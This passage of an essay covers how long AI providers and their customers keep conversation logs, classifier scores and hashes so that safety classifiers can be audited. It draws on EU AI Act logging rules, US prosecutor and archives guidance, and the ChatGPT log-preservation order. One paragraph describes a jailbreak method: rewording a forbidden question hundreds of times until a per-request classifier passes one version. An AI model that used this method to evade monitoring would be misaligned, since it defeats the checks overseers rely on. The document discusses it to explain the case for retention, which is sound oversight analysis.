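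Some text is kept for other reasons. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user sent feedback on them, and consumers' chats can remain until the user deletes them. These users are self-selected, so their chats can't be used to estimate how often the classifier misses harmful responses. But a single complaint about a harmful response that the classifier passed would prove that it missed one.

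The gap between two and seven years can also hurt the people whom the classifier flagged. In year five, Anthropic might still hold a score that marks a customer's chat as fraud, when neither side can read the chat to check whether the score was fair. Anthropic presumably keeps scores longer because they reveal less than text and help it recognise repeat offenders. If it had reviewed a random 1,000 flags while it had the text and stored the results, it could still show in year five how reliable the scores were in general, though an outsider would have to trust the reviewers. That would do little for a customer disputing a single score, and it would be fairer to her to delete the score when the text is deleted.

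### Minimum periods in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum time for keeping logs, but only for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who can borrow money. The online shop's refund agent would probably fall outside these rules.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can override both periods. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

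Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems to log "events", which need not be transcripts. For most systems, it describes what the logs should make possible, such as spotting risks and monitoring how the system operates, but doesn't list what they must contain. A recruiter's log might show that the software ranked a candidate 41st on Tuesday morning without including her CV or the software's output about it. An auditor could not use that log to decide whether the ranking was reasonable.

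The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the input data for searches that led to a match. An auditor can therefore look for wrong matches, but the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the faces that the system failed to match. A company creates the same gap when it saves only flagged outputs.

The six-month minimum is also fairly short. Anthropic took seven months to notice the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents, so a company that kept its logs only for the legal minimum could have deleted the evidence before anyone looked. Providers must keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years, so the description of its intended behaviour can outlast the logs of what it did by more than nine years.

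Under Article 73(6), a provider must investigate a serious incident and inform the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Once it has informed them, it may make the change even if the investigation is unfinished. The rule matters because investigators may need to rerun the system to find out why it failed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It covers the same high-risk systems as the logging rules, so it will have little practical effect before those rules start.

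### What American prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did and what people did around it, including their instructions and warnings.

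Robinson gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight, without any employee's involvement. If the deal later led to a federal investigation, prosecutors would ask whether independent staff could reconstruct the agent's actions across the company's own systems and those of third parties, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation had begun. Preserving the text is difficult if it is deleted after 30 days and the investigation starts on day 40.

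The memorandum says prosecutors should examine whether a company's choice of zero data retention was reasonable, given the risks and the other evidence the company kept. That seems the right question, because the prompts and replies pass through the company's own software, so it can keep a complete log even if its provider stores nothing. If the company keeps no log either, the only surviving trace of the conversation may be the provider's classifier result, such as a score of 0.91, which doesn't show what the agent did.

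The guidance does not oblige a company to keep anything. Smalley (2026) notes in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular method of keeping records. The guidance matters because prosecutors have discretion over whether to bring charges, and they weigh a company's compliance programme when they decide. It is unclear how they will treat a company that deleted its text to comply with European privacy law.

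### Intermediary records in federal agencies

The US government gives its own agencies more freedom to destroy such material. In August 2026, the National Archives issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, as Graham (2026) reported in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Under the guidance, prompts and outputs can become federal records if officials use them in certain ways, such as circulating them to colleagues or relying on them in a decision. Text that merely sits on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily count.

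An agency may destroy even a federal record early if it is "intermediary", meaning it was used to create a later record. Suppose an official asks a model to summarise 400 public comments on a proposed rule, writes a decision memo from the summary, and deletes the summary. If the model left out every objection from small businesses, a later reader could compare the comments with the memo and see that the objections were missing, but could not tell whether the model had omitted them or the official had read and ignored them. Generating a new summary would not help much, because a different model, or the same model run again, might include them.

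The government's general schedule for intermediary records excludes those that provide evidence of decision-making, so an official who relied on an AI summary should keep it. In one example from the guidance, an agency requires staff who answer freedom-of-information requests to keep the prompts they used to direct an AI's search, in case the agency later has to describe that search to a court. But someone has to recognise at the time that a summary matters, and one with an unflagged omission looks like a routine draft. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies that fail to create records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

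A company that copied this practice could struggle to give prosecutors a reliable account in the sense of the December memorandum. The agencies' rule works well for typing drafts and duplicate files, where the later record contains everything in the earlier one, but poorly for a model's summary, which is meant to leave things out.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A recent copyright case drew strong protest against keeping raw records. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for training models on their articles, and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced them. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats, so the remaining logs would understate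 how often ChatGPT reproduced articles.

OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, who had no part in the lawsuit. Someone who had deleted a chat about a medical symptom, for example, might feel betrayed, because they expected it to be erased. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve.

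OpenAI's duty to keep saving new chats ended in September 2025, and the dispute moved to a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The court ordered it to produce all 20 million, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. Conversations without any newspaper text were also relevant, partly because they showed what else people used ChatGPT for, which bore on OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use.

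OpenAI said that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If 0.01 per cent were relevant, the sample would contain about 2,000 of them, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 4 per cent of its value. The sample was nearly as good as the entire archive for making that estimate. But it could represent erased chats only if someone had saved them before the sample was drawn, and the court could not have fixed the omission afterwards.

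### The case for deleting the text

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. The possibility of a future audit is a weak purpose, because it would justify keeping everything forever. A planned audit of a stated size, with a deletion date, is much easier to defend. The GDPR also allows longer storage for research and statistics, with suitable safeguards.

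Hackers can also steal stored conversations, and courts can demand them. These risks grow the longer a company keeps the transcripts, while most of the transcripts become less useful to an auditor.

Retention can prevent independent testing. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule with Fable 5 in June 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it did not want to expose the questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. Many businesses also declined to use the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule exists because some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone rewords a forbidden question hundreds of times until one version works. A classifier that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it can miss the pattern.

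Storage cost is the weakest of the objections, at least for text. At four bytes a token, 100,000 shop conversations of 3,000 tokens each take up 1.2 gigabytes. Assuming a monthly price of two cents per gigabyte, storing them would cost between two and three cents a month. Screenshots and files from agent runs need far more space. The larger expense is securing the archive and finding one customer's data in it when she asks for a copy or for its deletion.

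Erasure also conflicts with a rule against ever editing saved entries. The shop would need an exception that lets it delete the customer's text and add a new entry with the date and reason. Later auditors would then know that the text had existed and that the shop had deleted it deliberately.

### Keeping less than everything

If the company saved a random 1.5 per cent of its unflagged outputs, an auditor could estimate how many violations the classifier misses, and the company would still delete nearly all customers' conversations on schedule. The sample would rarely help with a particular complaint, since an unflagged conversation has only a 1.5 per cent chance of being in it. The company could also keep conversations that someone has flagged or complained about, as long as it labels each one with the reason for keeping it. If it mixed May's 18,990 flagged outputs with the sample of about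 150,000 unflagged ones and lost the labels, an auditor would calculate a violation rate of about 5.3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

Redacted copies preserve more of each case. With the name and address removed, the kettle transcript still shows the leak, the missing photograph and the refund, so an auditor can check the judgment and rescore the text. Redaction works badly when the violation is disclosing a personal detail. If the agent gave one customer another customer's address and the software replaces both addresses with "ADDRESS", an auditor can't see the mistake. Numbered placeholders would fix this by showing that the agent disclosed "ADDRESS 2" to the person who lived at "ADDRESS 1".

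Redaction involves judgment, and the software will sometimes remove too much or too little, so the shop should store the software's version with each redacted copy. It should also hash the redacted text separately, since the original hash will no longer match. Even with names removed, the text can still identify someone, such as a customer who describes an unusual illness and her job in a small town.

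Restricting access keeps the full text but limits who can read it. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations that the company retains under its 30-day rule. A small set of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. An auditor with this kind of access could do everything described above for as long as the text is kept. However, the company would have to grant her access, and a court could still demand the text.

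Both companies have also begun to move away from storing the text themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which businesses can store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. When it detects a risk, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert, unless the customer chooses to share more, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

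Under OpenAI's arrangement, the customer holds the raw record and OpenAI holds a brief judgment. This is good for privacy but makes the classifier harder to audit, because an auditor would need permission from every customer. The text that customers volunteer would also be a skewed sample, since they have most reason to share it when they think a flag was wrong. A customer who is under suspicion would also hold the evidence against itself.

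The provider could reduce that last problem by keeping a hash of each transcript without its content. An auditor could then check that the customer's copies are unaltered and that none are missing. If the provider holds 1,000 hashes for the week in question and the customer produces 900 transcripts, she knows that 100 are missing, though not what was in them.

If the provider used plain hashes, anyone who had one could recover a short message or a form letter with one blank by hashing possible texts until one matched. An ordinary graphics card can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers within a minute. The provider can prevent such guessing by mixing a long random value into each transcript before hashing it, but the customer then has to store that value with the transcript so that the auditor can verify the copy.
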